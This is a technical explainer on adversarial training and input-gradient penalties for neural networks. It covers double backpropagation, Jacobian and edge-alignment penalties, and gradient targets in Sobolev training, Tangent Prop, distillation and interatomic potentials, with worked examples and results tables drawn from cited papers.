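The linear classifier that performs best under attack ignores the second coordinate, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs by 14.6 points. A larger training set wouldn't remove this loss. On real images, Bhusal and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost about ten points. Such losses are consistent with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' conclusion, based on several lines of evidence, that deep classifiers mainly use simple, brittle features.

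This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable for every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues give an example where many classifiers are perfectly accurate, ordinary training finds a fragile one, and adversarial training finds one that is also perfectly robust. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the usual loss to adversarial training's difficulty in learning certain features. It redesigns the training labels to make the task easier to learn while still giving correct guidance, and reports higher accuracy than related methods both with and without an attack.

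On MNIST, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy. Nøkland's one-step method reduced the test error of a fully connected network with logistic units from 1.60% to 0.95%, and that of a ReLU network from 1.40% to 0.78%. On CIFAR-10, he found an effect similar to dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training to reduce overfitting. Reduced overfitting may have improved the networks' accuracy more than giving up fragile patterns lowered it.

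The choice between the gradient and its signs seems to matter little on MNIST. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports 78 errors on 10,000 test digits for a version based on the gradient's length and 84 for the sign version, a difference too small to establish which is better.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvProp, which trains a network on both original and adversarial images. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread. These statistics differ between original and adversarial images, so AdvProp keeps a separate set of normalisation layers for each and uses only the set for original images at test time. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 percentage points. The method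 was designed to improve accuracy on unaltered images, so the gain doesn't show that a network can withstand strong attacks without losing accuracy.

Language models can also benefit from small changes to their token embeddings during training. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several gradient steps on the embeddings while fine-tuning a model. This raised the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. Text models may avoid some of the accuracy loss because users can only supply real tokens, each with a fixed embedding in the model's table. Making the model less sensitive to points between those embeddings needn't remove evidence that it uses on real text.

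This benefit may not depend on the gradient. Jain and colleagues (2023) report that NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning, improved the answers of several chat models. The two methods were tested on different models and tasks, so a fair test would require fine-tuning the same model with gradient-based and random changes of equal size.

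## Penalising the size of the input gradient

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive by perturbing every batch to raise the loss. Adding the size of the input gradient to the training objective is more direct, because each weight update then lowers both the loss and the sensitivity. Comparing networks trained with and without this penalty can also test whether the correlation Novak and colleagues found between sensitivity and generalisation is causal.

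The method is much older than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term based on the Jacobian to the usual loss, so that small changes in the input would change the output less. They reported better accuracy on new characters and named the algorithm double backpropagation.

### Double backpropagation, pass by pass

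One common version of the objective is

L + λR, with R = ½‖∇ₓL‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights affect R in two ways. They multiply the error signals on the way back to the input, and they also determine the output, and therefore the error from which the backward pass starts. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, derives the weight gradient of R for many kinds of network, using four passes. For the small network at (1, 2) with target 3, they go:

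1. Forward pass. As before, the output is 4 and the error is 1.
2. Backward pass to the input. This gives the familiar error signal (0, 2) and loss gradient (2, 1), so R = 2.5.
3. Back through the backward pass, from the input up to the output. The derivative of R with respect to the loss gradient is the loss gradient itself, (2, 1). The first-layer weights turn it into (1, 2.5), the inactive ReLU removes the first entry, and the output weights give 2·2.5 = 5. This is the rate at which R changes with the error that started pass 2.
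4. Back through the forward pass, from the output down to the first layer. The error is the output minus the target, so R also changes with the output at a rate of 5. Multiplying by the output weight of 2 gives 10 at the active hidden unit.

The gradient of R with respect to the active row, (1, 0.5), has two parts. The first is the error signal from pass 2 times the vector that started pass 3, which is 2·(2, 1) = (4, 2). The second is the value from pass 4 times the input, which is 10·(1, 2) = (10, 20). They add up to (14, 22).

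The gradient of the ordinary loss for this row is (2, 4), about 6 degrees away from (14, 22), so the penalty changes the update's direction only slightly. The second part, (10, 20), is five times the ordinary gradient, because one way to shrink the loss gradient is to reduce the error, which training does anyway. The first part, (4, 2), is what a penalty on the score gradient would give, and is about 37 degrees away from (2, 4).

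Etmann also counts the matrix products in training, excluding those that form the weight gradients. For a network with L layers, ordinary training takes 2L − 1 products and double backpropagation takes 4L − 1. With 20 layers, that is 39 and 79, so the penalty roughly doubles the work.

### The link with adversarial training

To first order, the worst-case change raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of its gradient, so adversarial training approximately minimises

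L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁.

In the small network, the L1 norm of the input gradient is 3, and the gradient of that norm with respect to the active row of weights is (8, 14). With ε = 0.1, the gradient of the penalised objective is (2, 4) + 0.1·(8, 14) = (2.8, 5.4). Training on the altered input (1.1, 2.1) gave (2.86, 5.46), so the two methods would make almost the same update.

Other limits on the attacker lead to other penalties. A limit on the length of the whole change gives the L2 norm of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, consider an attacker who can go any distance but pays a cost proportional to the distance squared, and this gives the squared norm. (For a fixed limit, their formula divides the norm by the limit where it should multiply, which is presumably a misprint.)

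Adding random noise to the input also penalises the size of the gradient. With squared error, noise of variance σ² raises the loss by about σ²/2 times the squared length of the score gradient, or 2.5σ² in the small network. With σ = 0.1 this is 0.025, while a worst-case change with ε = 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.3.

The approximation gets worse as ε grows, because it leaves out the curvature of the loss. With ε = 1, the penalised gradient for the active row is (10, 18), but training on the altered input gives (16, 24).

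It also fails where the network fits an example exactly. With either of the earlier alternatives for the active row, (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.75), the loss gradient and the penalty are zero, although the second row gives a lower loss in adversarial training. A penalty on the score gradient would distinguish the rows, but the norm determines which row it favours. The score gradient's L1 norm is smaller with the second row (1.5, compared with 2 for the first), while its L2 norm is smaller with the first (1.41, compared with 1.5 for the second).

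A further problem is that the penalty measures the gradient only at the training inputs. Finlay and Oberman write the worst-case loss as at most

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ + ω(ε),

where ω(ε) is the largest error that the linear approximation can make within the limit. If ω is large, an attack can succeed even where the gradient is tiny, as happens with gradient masking. In their CIFAR-10 experiments this didn't seem to happen. For changes of length 0.5, their estimate of ω fell from 1.80 in an ordinary network to 0.02 with a strong penalty, the same value as with adversarial training. These are estimates from sampled inputs, so they don't guarantee robustness.

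### Penalising the loss gradient or the Jacobian

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applied Drucker and Le Cun's idea to modern classifiers by penalising the input gradient of the usual classification loss. On images of digits and house numbers, the penalised networks were much harder to fool with adversarial examples made for other networks, but they still seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

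The loss-gradient penalty weakens during training because the loss gradient shrinks as a classifier becomes confident about its training examples. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) suggest that this is why the penalty's strength needed careful tuning. The best value was 50 in one of their MNIST experiments and 0.01 in one on CIFAR-10.

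A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits doesn't fade in this way, but a network can reduce it without becoming more robust. Suppose again that the small network's output is the logit for class A and class B always has a logit of 3.8. At (1, 2), A leads by 0.2, and the gradient of the lead has an L1 norm of 3, so no change smaller than 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067 per coordinate can alter the decision. Halving both logits cuts the squared Jacobian norm by three quarters, but it halves both the lead and its gradient, so this limit stays at 0.067. The ordinary loss partly prevents this, since smaller logits mean less confidence in correct answers.

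The full Jacobian also takes much more computation. By Etmann's count, the penalty alone takes L + C(3L − 1) products for C classes, which is 610 for 20 layers and ten classes. He gives a faster method for ReLU networks that needs 439. Varga and colleagues avoid most of the work by giving each logit a random weight r, with mean zero and variance 1, and penalising the gradient of the weighted sum:

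E‖Jᵀr‖² = ‖J‖²_F.

As with random noise on the input, the cross terms average to zero because the random weights are independent. One gradient per example is therefore enough to estimate the squared Frobenius norm. With 2,000 MNIST training images, the random version reached 97.79% test accuracy and the full version 97.76%, so using the estimate doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

| What the penalty is on | Needs the label | Gradients per example | Fades as confidence grows |
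|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Yes | 1 | Only if the answer is correct |
| All logits | No | One per class | No |
| All probabilities | No | One per class | Yes, even if the answer is wrong |
| Random sum of logits | No | 1 | No |

### A shortcut with finite differences

Finlay and Oberman avoid differentiating a derivative. They compute the loss gradient once, take the unit vector d that points in its direction, and measure how much the loss rises after a small step h:

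‖∇ₓL‖² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)².

The software then treats d as a constant and computes the weight gradient of the right-hand side by ordinary backpropagation. Ignoring how d depends on the weights makes almost no difference when h is tiny, because d already points in the steepest direction and turning it slightly hardly changes the slope along it. In the small network with h = 0.01, the estimate is 5.11 instead of 5, and for the active row, the gradient of half the estimate is about (14.2, 22.3) instead of (14, 22).

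The estimate is too high because the loss curves upwards over the step. Finlay and Oberman regard this as an advantage, since the method then also penalises some of the curvature that a pure gradient penalty misses. On CIFAR-10 networks, the method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. These are their results for penalties on the squared L1 norm. Each figure for a network under attack uses the most successful of several attacks, including one that needs no gradient.

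| CIFAR-10 training | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five percentage points more robust than their best models, but at ε = 8/255 the gap to the best adversarially trained network is nearly 13 points. The network trained with the smaller attacks also beat both penalised networks on every accuracy measure reported. The penalty's advantage was that training took less than half as long as adversarial training.

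On ImageNet, the stronger penalty raised training time from 20 to 34 hours on four graphics cards. The network's top five guesses included the correct class for 47% of images under attacks of size 2/255, up from 10%, but for only 4% under attacks of size 8/255.

### Effects on ordinary accuracy

Varga and colleagues tested penalties on unaltered images, mostly with very small training sets, where overfitting is worst. Each number below is the average of ten runs with 2,000 training images. The confidence penalty discourages very certain predictions and needs no input gradient.

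| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.39% | 55.63% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 97.89% | 57.45% |
| Random-logit penalty | 97.79% | 59.24% |
| Confidence penalty | 97.57% | 58.30% |

The random-logit penalty's 3.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 is probably not due to chance, since accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. Its 0.9-point lead over the confidence penalty is much less certain. On MNIST, combining the loss-gradient penalty with the confidence penalty gave 98.07% accuracy, so the two penalties may reduce different kinds of overfitting. Neither gradient penalty noticeably helped a network with batch normalisation on MNIST.

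The benefit shrinks with more data. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with augmentation, the baseline reached 93.71%, and the best of seven loss-gradient penalties reached 94.14%. Six of the seven beat the baseline, but Varga and colleagues ran each setting, including the baseline, only once. The random-logit penalty, which had worked best with 2,000 images, gained at most 0.03 points here and usually lowered accuracy.

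A network could satisfy the penalty by being flat at each training point and steep everywhere else. Varga and colleagues tested for this by fitting a network to 100 noisy points on a sine curve. The penalty made the fitted curve smoother between the points as well as at them. At the best penalty strength, the error on new points fell to about a tenth of the baseline's, while the strongest penalty flattened the curve and raised the error to about 120 times the baseline's. They also checked that the network could fit a staircase with a flat step at each point, so the training process was the reason it didn't learn one. A curve with one input is a much easier test than images, where the training points are far apart in thousands of dimensions.

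### Gradient penalties on discriminators

In a generative adversarial network, the generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the sample being scored, and the discriminator changes throughout training. Penalising the size of this gradient helps the two networks converge.

Suppose every real image is the number 0, the generator always outputs its one weight θ, and the discriminator's score for an input x is wx. The discriminator's input gradient is then w. The generator is trained to raise wθ and the discriminator to lower it. The right solution is θ = 0 with w = 0, because a nonzero w would push θ away from 0.

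If training starts from θ = 1 and w = 0 and both networks update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, the discriminator makes w negative, which moves θ towards 0. But w is still negative when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots and the two weights circle the solution. After 100 steps, their distance from it has grown from 1 to 1.64. Adding half the squared score gradient, ½w², to the discriminator's loss reduces the distance after 100 steps to about 0.008.

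Gulrajani and colleagues (2017) used a different penalty, (‖∇ₓD‖ − 1)², at points between real and generated images. It pushes the length of the discriminator's gradient towards 1 instead of 0. They chose 1 because their loss is meant to estimate a distance between two distributions, and the estimate is valid only if the discriminator's slope never exceeds 1. Varga and colleagues got the idea for their accuracy experiments from this penalty.

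*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3GAN, which penalises the squared score gradient on both real and generated images and uses a loss that compares the two kinds of image in pairs. On a test made from stacked digits, training diverged when the penalty applied only to real images and succeeded when it applied to both. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues report that R3GAN surpasses StyleGAN2, an earlier generator, on several image datasets. They use the penalty to stabilise training, so these results aren't evidence that it makes classifiers more accurate or robust.

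### Robustness on ImageNet

Until recently, no gradient penalty on ordinary images had come close to adversarial training on a large dataset. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) began by comparing the gradients of public ImageNet classifiers. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 with ordinary training and 37 with adversarial training. For ResNet-50, the norms were 3,013 and 57.

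Within each robust network, the norm was also several times smaller on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed than on images where it succeeded. But a small norm can mean that the attack had no useful gradient to follow. For the ordinary ResNet-50, PGD failed on only 25 of 10,000 images, and the norm averaged 0.03 on those images, but AutoAttack fooled the network on all 25.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a Swin-B with the L1 penalty, using the objective

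0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇ₓL‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. Relative to the loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as in the first-order approximation of adversarial training. The network started from pretrained weights and trained for 100 epochs on natural images, without any attack. The adversarially trained network had the same start, and its training used three-step PGD at 4/255. The attacked columns show accuracy under AutoAttack.

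| Swin-B on ImageNet | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 |

The penalised network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one, and each batch took 1.85 seconds, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training. Both methods lost about the same amount of ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered ordinary accuracy to about 76.2%.

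Gradient masking seems an unlikely explanation. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and examples made for the adversarially trained network were less successful than direct attacks. Adversarial training with a single sign step, which the L1 penalty approximates, did collapse in the same setting. At one point the network trained this way classified 52% of images correctly under the single-step attack but fewer than 10% under a 100-step attack.

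The remaining gap between the penalty and three-step adversarial training grew with ε, as the first-order argument predicts. The two robust networks had gradients of the same average length at the original images, but the loss, the gradient and its relative curvature all rose faster in the penalised network further along the direction of an attack. Adversarial training measures the loss at the attacked images, while the penalty measures only the slope of the loss at the original ones.

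Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried starting from the adversarially trained network and penalising the gradient at adversarial images instead. Robust accuracy was 56.49%, only 0.37 points higher than with adversarial training alone, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.58 points.

On CIFAR-10, the penalised network had higher ordinary accuracy than the adversarially trained one (77.7% against 69.8%) and slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (39.6% against 42.1%). The comparison is less impressive because both networks were weak. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which has a different architecture, scores 44.04% under the same attack. On ImageNet, the MeanSparse network at the top of Bunzel's ranking scores 62.12% at 4/255, more than ten points above the penalised Swin-B. These two networks also differ in more than their training method, so the gap doesn't show how robust a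 gradient penalty could make a stronger starting network.

### Why smooth activation functions matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success mainly to the activation function. Swin-B uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU but without the corner at zero. In a ReLU network, a tiny change in the weights can make the penalty jump.

Suppose training gradually changes the small network's first row from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5). The first hidden unit stays off at the input (1, 2), so the output doesn't change and R stays at 2.5. Once the row passes (1, −0.5), the unit switches on, the loss gradient jumps from (2, 1) to about (3, 0.5), and R jumps to about 4.6. The penalty's gradient for the first row was zero until then, so the update did nothing to steer training away from the jump. With a smooth activation function, the penalty would rise gradually and its gradient would oppose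 the change.

To test this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or the similar function SiLU, and briefly retrained it. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with both methods.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Penalty: no attack | Penalty: 4/255 | Adversarial: no attack | Adversarial: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
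| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised the penalised network's robust accuracy by 23 points and the adversarially trained network's by only one. Earlier work had underestimated the effect of jumps in the gradient of ReLU networks. Etmann expected averaging over a batch to smooth them out, and Varga and colleagues hadn't noticed any problems. Both used much smaller tasks than ImageNet, where robustness may need a penalty strong enough for the jumps to matter.

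However, all three versions used the same penalty strength. The ReLU network did badly at that strength, but it might have done better with a weaker penalty. Finlay and Oberman got useful robustness from ReLU networks with finite differences, perhaps partly because comparing the loss at two points can detect a unit that switches on between them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed if the early learning rate was too high or the optimiser wasn't adaptive.

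### Concentrating gradients on image edges

Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in where their gradients are large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared saliency maps with maps of image edges, which measure how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. The correlation between the logarithms of the two maps was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both robust versions. The ordinary network was most sensitive in flat regions such as plain backgrounds.

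They then trained a network to have gradients that match the edges, without using attacks or penalising the gradients' size. For each image, the method picks a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigns higher probability, and rewards a high cosine between that class's score gradient and the edge map. Software computes the edge map, so the method doesn't need the human annotations that some other gradient penalties use. The resulting Swin-B classified 76.80% of unaltered images correctly and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its accuracy under attack was about 60% of what adversarial training achieved.

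Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that image-like gradients directly cause robustness, but one of their failed attempts counts against this. When they matched the edges to the absolute values of the score gradient, the saliency maps looked like the images but the network wasn't robust, because the gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels. The successful version also required the signs to agree along an edge, which rules out this pattern. The gradient's smoothness may therefore matter more than its resemblance to the image. The gradient might also have become shorter during training, even though the objective set no target for its length.

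## Training the input gradient towards a known target

A penalty on the size of the input gradient pushes it towards zero, which is right only where the output shouldn't depend on the input. In some problems the correct derivative is available, at least in part, and the training objective can include it as a second target:

½(f(x) − y)² + (λ/2)·‖∇ₓf(x) − t‖²,

where f is the output, y is the target for its value, t is the target for the score gradient, and λ sets the weight of the gradient error. If t is zero, the second term is the familiar penalty on the score gradient. Whatever t is, training needs double backpropagation.

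Two earlier alternatives for the small network's active row, (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.75), both give the correct output of 3, but their score gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1.5). If the correct derivative is (0, 1.5), the second row has no error, while the first has a gradient error of 0.625λ.

### What a slope adds to a value

Suppose the function to learn is f(x) = x², and the only training example is f(1) = 1. Infinitely many straight lines a + bx fit this example, since they only need a + b = 1. If the example also includes the slope at x = 1, which is 2, only the line 2x − 1 fits. At x = 1.1, this line gives 1.2, close to the true 1.21, while the flat line that fits the value but not the slope gives 1.

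A parabola has three coefficients, so its value and slope at x = 1 leave one of them undetermined. For x², the value is 1 and the slope is 2, and every function of the form 2x − 1 + c(x − 1)² matches both. The value at one more point, such as 0 at x = 0, gives c = 1 and recovers x².

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) use this kind of counting in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* to argue that a network needs less data when it is also trained on slopes. Determining a polynomial of degree n takes n + 1 points, or about half as many if each comes with its slope. The paper gives the number of points with slopes as n/2 rounded up, which is one too few for even n, as the parabola shows. For a network with d inputs, an example and its gradient supply d + 1 numbers instead of one. These are enough to determine one linear piece of a ReLU network, but the pieces share weights, so the saving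 in practice is hard to predict.

The experiments used seven standard benchmark functions for optimisers, with 20, 100 or 10,000 training points. Adding slopes to the training targets reduced the test error on six of the seven, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, a surface covered in small bumps, where the slopes made the fit worse unless there were many training points.

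The slopes of Ackley's function were correct, but they described the bumps instead of the overall shape. Similarly, adding a fine ripple like the earlier one, 0.001·sin(1000x), to x² raises the slope at x = 1 from 2 to 2.56. A line with that slope predicts 1.256 at x = 1.1, where the function's value is about 1.21.

A low training error doesn't show that the target slopes are right, because a network can fit slopes that contradict the target values. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that no smooth function can match contradictory values and slopes everywhere, but that a ReLU network can match any values and slopes at a finite number of points. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that training can find such a fit if the network is wide enough and the inputs are far enough apart. For example, a network could fit the values of x² with slopes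 of zero by learning a staircase like the one Varga and colleagues tried.

### Known invariances

Someone building a digit classifier may not know the full gradient, but does know that a slight rotation of the image shouldn't change the answer. *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1992) turns this knowledge into a target:

1. Rotate the image by a tiny angle.
2. Subtract the original image and divide by the angle. The result, called the tangent vector, gives the rate at which each pixel changes as the image turns.
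3. Multiply the Jacobian by the tangent vector to get the rate at which the outputs change.
4. Add the squared difference between this rate and the desired one, usually zero, to the loss.

The third step takes one forward pass through a linearised copy of the network, so it doesn't require computing the whole Jacobian. Unlike a penalty on the gradient's size, the method restricts the gradient only in the chosen directions. If the small network's output should depend only on the sum of its inputs, moving the input along (1, −1) should not change the output. A gradient of (1, 1) meets this condition and still lets the output vary with the sum, but with a gradient of (0, 1.5) the output changes at a rate of −1.5 along that direction.

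Simard and colleagues compared the method with training on distorted copies of the data. The task was to learn a function of one variable that was flat around three points. One network trained on several points from each flat part, and the other trained on one point from each, with a target slope of zero. The network with target slopes reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through its data, while the other needed 8,000. Each pass also took less computation, so on this problem, which suits the method perfectly, training with target slopes was about ten times faster overall.

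Most invariances hold only for small changes. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, for example. This is less of a problem when training towards a target slope than when training on distorted copies, because the slope describes only what happens very close to the original image. But if the invariance is false even for very small changes, the network learns the wrong function. If the small network's correct gradient is (0, 1.5) and training forces it to (1, 1), the output at (1.1, 2) will be 3.1 when it should still be 3.

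### A teacher network's derivatives

In distillation, a small student network learns to copy the outputs of a larger teacher. Software can differentiate the teacher at any input, so exact target slopes are available for the price of some computation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, relate fitting these slopes to a simpler method, which adds random noise to the inputs and trains the student to match the teacher's outputs. For a single output, with T for the teacher, S for the student and noise of variance σ² in each coordinate,

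expected (T(x + noise) − S(x + noise))² ≈ (T(x) − S(x))² + σ²‖∇ₓT − ∇ₓS‖².

Training a network to match a target's outputs on noisy inputs also trains it to match the target's derivatives, without double backpropagation. An explicit gradient term in the loss gives the average effect of the noise without sampling it.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, with a nine-layer teacher trained on all the data and a four-layer student trained on part of it. To save computation, they matched the gradient of only one score per image. The table shows the student's test accuracy.

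| Images per class | Labels only | Labels and teacher's outputs | Labels, outputs and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 44.9% | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| 500 (all) | 54.3% | 56.7% | 54.6% |

The gradients helped most with five or ten images per class, and with the full dataset they lowered accuracy by about two points. Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain the reversal. The teacher's accuracy was only 64.8%, so some of its gradients were probably poor targets, and a small student may have lacked the capacity to copy them and still fit the outputs as well.

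They also used a teacher trained on ImageNet to train a student to classify indoor scenes. The optimiser couldn't reduce the gradient error when they tried to match the gradients of the outputs. Matching the gradients of summed hidden-layer values worked, but improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.3 points over matching the teacher's outputs alone.

Czarnecki and colleagues found a similarly small gain from adding gradient targets. They trained a helper network to predict a classifier's loss from its hidden activations, and the layers below used the helper's input gradient for their updates instead of waiting for the real backward pass. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 88.5% accuracy when the helper learned from real gradients alone, 93.2% when it learned from loss values alone, and 93.5% with both. Loss values were the more useful target, even though the helper was used only to supply gradients.

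*Leveraging Intrinsic Gradient Information for Further Training of Differentiable Machine Learning Models* (2021) applies known derivatives more widely and reports improvements for generative adversarial networks and linear regression.

### Human marks of irrelevant regions

People can rarely say how steeply a score should change with a pixel, but they often know that a pixel shouldn't matter. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a method that he, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had published a year earlier as *Right for the Right Reasons*. An annotator marks the irrelevant coordinates of an example by setting A_d = 1 for them and 0 for the rest. The loss then includes

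λ₁ · Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)²,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The relevant coordinates have no target, because nobody knows how large their gradients should be. With two classes, the gradient in this formula is 1 − 2p times the gradient of the logit difference. The penalty therefore stays strong when the classifier is confident, but disappears when p is exactly 0.5.

Ross tested the method on Decoy MNIST, where each digit image has a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade identifies the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on ordinary MNIST. Because the shade had only ten values in training, a network could have met the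 target of zero gradient and still used the shade, if its output was flat around each value and changed between them. The test accuracy suggests that the network didn't do this.

Correct marks can also reduce the amount of data needed. In another of Ross's datasets, the class of a tiny coloured image can be identified by either of two rules, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. When he marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

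Marking the corners as irrelevant, although they do identify the class, lowered accuracy until the network had enough data to learn the other rule. With a very large λ₁, the network did no better than guessing. Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁, because the validation images may contain the same misleading clue as the training images. Ross recommends raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

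### Fitting the forces on atoms

The main practical use of target gradients is in models of atomic energy, where the gradient is itself a physical quantity that people want to predict. A machine-learned interatomic potential takes the types and positions of a group of atoms and predicts their energy V. The force on atom j is

F_j = −∂V/∂r_j,

where r_j is its position. If x² is the energy of a bond stretched by x, for example, the force at x = 1 is −2, which pulls the atoms back together. The training data come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations that the model learns to imitate. Since every atom has three coordinates, a structure of N atoms supplies one energy and 3N force components. For 100 atoms, that is 300 extra targets.

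A typical loss is

w_E(V − V*)² + w_F · Σ_j ‖−∂V/∂r_j − F*_j‖²,

where the stars mark the reference values and the two weights balance energies against forces. The predicted force is already a derivative with respect to the input, so fitting it needs double backpropagation. In the one-weight model V = wx², for example, the force is −2wx, and the derivative that shows how to correct w is −2x.

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured how much the forces help. They trained the same kind of network on structures of liquid water in several ways:

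| Training targets | How the model gets its forces | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energies | Not applicable | 4.7 | Not reported |
| Energies and forces | Differentiates the energy | 0.55 | 19.4 |
| Energies and forces | Predicts them directly | 1.42 | 24.8 |

Fitting the slope of the energy reduced the error in the energy by a factor of more than eight. This is a much larger benefit than Srinivas and Fleuret found for image classifiers, probably because the reference forces are derivatives of the function the model has to learn, whereas a teacher's gradients describe only the teacher.

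The energies are still useful as targets, because training on forces emphasises fast vibrations, while researchers often want to study slow motions. In a warm material, a stiff bond and a slow collective motion have about the same average potential energy, but if the bond vibrates ten times as fast and the masses are equal, its average squared force is 100 times larger.

The reference energies and forces can also be slightly inconsistent with each other, for example because a calculation stopped too early or used an approximation common for metals. A model that computes forces by differentiating its predicted energy then can't fit both exactly across all structures. Bigi and colleagues suggest this may be one reason models that predict forces separately have done well on some datasets with many metals.

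### Differentiating the energy or predicting forces directly

A model that predicts forces directly needs no backward pass to the atomic positions. According to Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, computing forces by differentiation takes two to three times as much computation as predicting them directly. Bigi and colleagues give a similar figure for running a model and a factor of three for training it.

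Direct prediction was less accurate for water, but *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that direct models often had lower training and validation errors. Lysogorskiy and colleagues think this may be because direct models can fit forces without keeping them consistent with an energy. The direct models still did consistently worse on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials.

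Predicting forces directly, rather than as derivatives of an energy, causes trouble in simulations. Forces derived from an energy do no net work around a closed loop, but directly predicted forces can. Suppose the correct force at (x, y) is (−x, −y), and a direct model predicts (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x). The error is only 1% of the force, but it adds 0.01·2π ≈ 0.063 units of energy on each anticlockwise trip around a circle of radius 1. These additions don't average out, so a simulated particle can keep gaining energy.

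Bigi and colleagues measure this inconsistency as the share of the force's Jacobian that isn't symmetric, which is about 0.01 in the example. It was 0.004 for their direct water model and 0.015 for ORB-v2, a general-purpose direct model. In a simulation that should have conserved energy, the water heated up by about seven degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with the water model, and about ten times faster with ORB-v2. ORB-v2 was at a disadvantage because it hadn't been trained on the water data. With the model that differentiated its energy, the water stayed near its starting temperature.

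A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds during a simulation, can remove the extra heat. One that acted strongly on each atom separately kept the temperature correct but slowed diffusion about fivefold, which more than cancelled the speed advantage of direct forces. One that controlled only the total kinetic energy left the water model's oxygen atoms about 10 degrees too hot and its hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold.

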